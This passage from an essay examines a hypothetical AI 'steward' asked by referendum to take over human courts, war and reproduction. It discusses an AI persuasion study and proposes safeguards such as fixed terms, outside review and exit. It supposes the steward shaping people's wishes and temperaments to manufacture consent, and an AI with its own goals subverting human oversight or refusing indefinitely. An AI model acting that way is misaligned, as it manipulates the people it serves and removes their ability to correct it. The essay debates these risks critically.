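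These requirements conflict. If the steward made everybody study law, it would treat contented people as failed judges, but if it granted the whole request at once, it would leave them like Bradbury's boy. Christian accepts that care at the end of life can't aim at independence as parenting does, but this exception doesn't cover the descendants, who can still learn.

### Contentment made by the steward

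The steward's case for dropping the charter rests on what people want and how content they are, and the steward can influence both. It answers most of their questions, teaches their children, and may be the source of everything they know about human courts.

AI systems can already change minds better than expert humans can, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people how far they agreed with a British policy proposal, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a typed conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Some talked to one of 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions), who had chosen the issues and been paid to research them. The debaters shifted opinion 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI systems shifted it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Of the people who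 initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader, depending on the group of persuaders.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it could produce. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 and only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. People were also bad at spotting falsehoods, and whether they thought their partner had lied had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

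These effects mostly wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants, typically after ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. So one conversation before the referendum wouldn't explain a vote of nine in ten. But the steward talks to people every day from childhood, and no experiment has tested anything like that. The study also measured opinions about policy, which may be easier to change than how satisfied people are with their lives.

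The steward might be able to change what people want without arguing with anyone. If schools stop teaching law, people may stop wanting courts for the same reason that Tomas stopped asking for walks. Control over reproduction would give the steward more influence than any argument, because it could choose the temperament of the next generation. Forster's machine killed the infants who would have been unhappy in its care, and a steward could get the same result without killing anyone by selecting genes for placidity. The steward therefore shouldn't use people's contentment as a reason to take over reproduction, since it could then produce as much contentment as it liked.

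One way to detect this problem is to ask what the steward would have done if the vote had gone the other way. Suppose nine in ten had asked to extend the charter to hospitals. If the steward would have called the request confused and offered them more education, it follows their wishes only when it agrees with them.

AI developers already publish documents about how their models should behave. Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, who wrote much of *Claude's constitution* for Anthropic, credit several Claude models with contributing to it. Such help does little harm while people can judge the result for themselves, but it would be worrying if the steward helped draft the charter's replacement.

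In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany objects that the constitution avoids some hard questions, such as what happens if Claude's loyalty to Anthropic conflicts with its commitment to helping people trust what they learn. This matters for users' autonomy because someone who hears only what suits a company isn't really making up her own mind. An AI steward would face a worse version of this conflict, because it would itself gain the power.

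Developers also have to choose between obedience and judgment. A commenter on *Claude's new constitution*, a LessWrong post, says OpenAI's strategy is to make models obey orders, while Anthropic's is to give them long-term goals. OpenAI might not accept this description. Some of the commenter's acquaintances prefer obedience, because an AI with long-term goals may more easily decide to subvert human oversight for the greater good. An obedient steward would drop the charter right after the vote without asking how people came to want that, while one with its own view of the greater good might refuse forever. Neither response seems right, because the descendants have a real claim to decide but may have had little chance to think about it independently.

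### Teaching people before asking again

The steward could offer to restore people's ability to run the courts and then ask them again. One objection is that people can choose a judge without being able to try a case, just as Tomas could choose a surgeon without being able to operate.

This is a good objection, but Tomas could ask a second surgeon whether the first was any good. If no human can follow a trial, the descendants have only the steward's word that its verdicts are fair. A few hundred volunteers who could read a case file and argue with the steward's reasoning might be enough for everyone else to make an informed choice.

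The steward could train the volunteers for several years and let them try some real cases, with safeguards for the accused. It could then publish both sets of results and hold a second vote. If nine in ten still wanted to hand over the courts after seeing people run them, the steward would have very little reason to refuse.

If nobody volunteered, the steward could pay people or shorten the training, but it shouldn't conscript them. It could still take over the courts for a limited time, because someone has to try the next murder case. It shouldn't treat that as permission to take over war or reproduction.

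### Rules for a steward

The charter case suggests three rules. The first is that any power people hand over should return to them after a fixed term unless they renew it, and that enough people should stay trained to take it back. Jefferson's nineteen years would be an adequate term.

One objection is that waiting also does harm, as in the electricity grid case. If human courts convict 400 innocent people a year and the steward would convict 40, ten years of preparing for a second vote would mean 3,600 more wrongful convictions, and nobody could give those people back their years in prison. A steward that ignored these convictions would be making the same mistake a nursing home makes when it counts Vera's falls and overlooks her muscle loss.

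The rule should therefore compare the harm of waiting with the harm of acting, and the result will differ across parts of the charter. The steward could take over the courts soon, for one term and with a right of appeal to the human volunteers, because most wrong verdicts can be reopened. But nobody can undo a war that destroys a city, or give a grown woman different genes, so the steward should be much slower to accept power over war or people's genes.

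Madison would have objected to the fixed term itself. He feared that regular expiry dates would encourage factions and might leave a country with no government if people failed to renew it in time. The steward could reduce this danger by ending the terms in different regions in different years, so that a failed renewal closes only a few courts. People would still fight over each renewal, but some fighting may be acceptable if it means they are asked whether they want to renew.

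The second rule is outside review. Before the steward acts on a request to increase its power, people who don't rely on it for information should check how the request came about. They would need their own archives and teachers, and perhaps an AI that somebody else had built. The steward shouldn't campaign before the vote. When people ask it questions, its answers should be about as long and as fast as a person's, and a skilled opponent should answer the same questions alongside it.

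After two hundred years, there may be nobody outside the steward's influence to review its decisions. Human reviewers will have grown up in a world it runs, and a second AI might share its flaws or cooperate with it. If the steward raised a few hundred children separately to be its critics, it would shape them too, and they might oppose it only because that was their job. They could also become a small ruling class that overrides nine in ten of their neighbours. It would be safer to let the critics publish their findings and delay a transfer by a year or two, but not block it. That would give humanity about as much protection as Tomas gets if Ingrid sends his bank statements to her brother.

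The third rule is exit, meaning that the one in ten who voted to keep the charter should be able to live under it in places of their own. The steward should still provide them with medicine and let them come back. The steward would also learn something from them, because everyone else could visit and see what human courts are like in practice.

However, a right to leave is worth little to people who would starve without the steward, so the steward would have to help them get started. It also couldn't let them keep every power in the charter. A small region that can start a war puts everyone else at risk, so the region might keep its courts and its say over reproduction but have to share decisions about war with its neighbours.

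Children are a harder case because a couple who leave take their daughter with them, and she never voted for the charter any more than the founders' descendants did. When she turns eighteen, the steward could offer her a year in its care, with a guaranteed place if she wants to stay. Young people who grew up in its care should get the same offer in reverse. If many of them spent a year among human judges and then chose to go home, that would be much better evidence of contentment than the referendum was.
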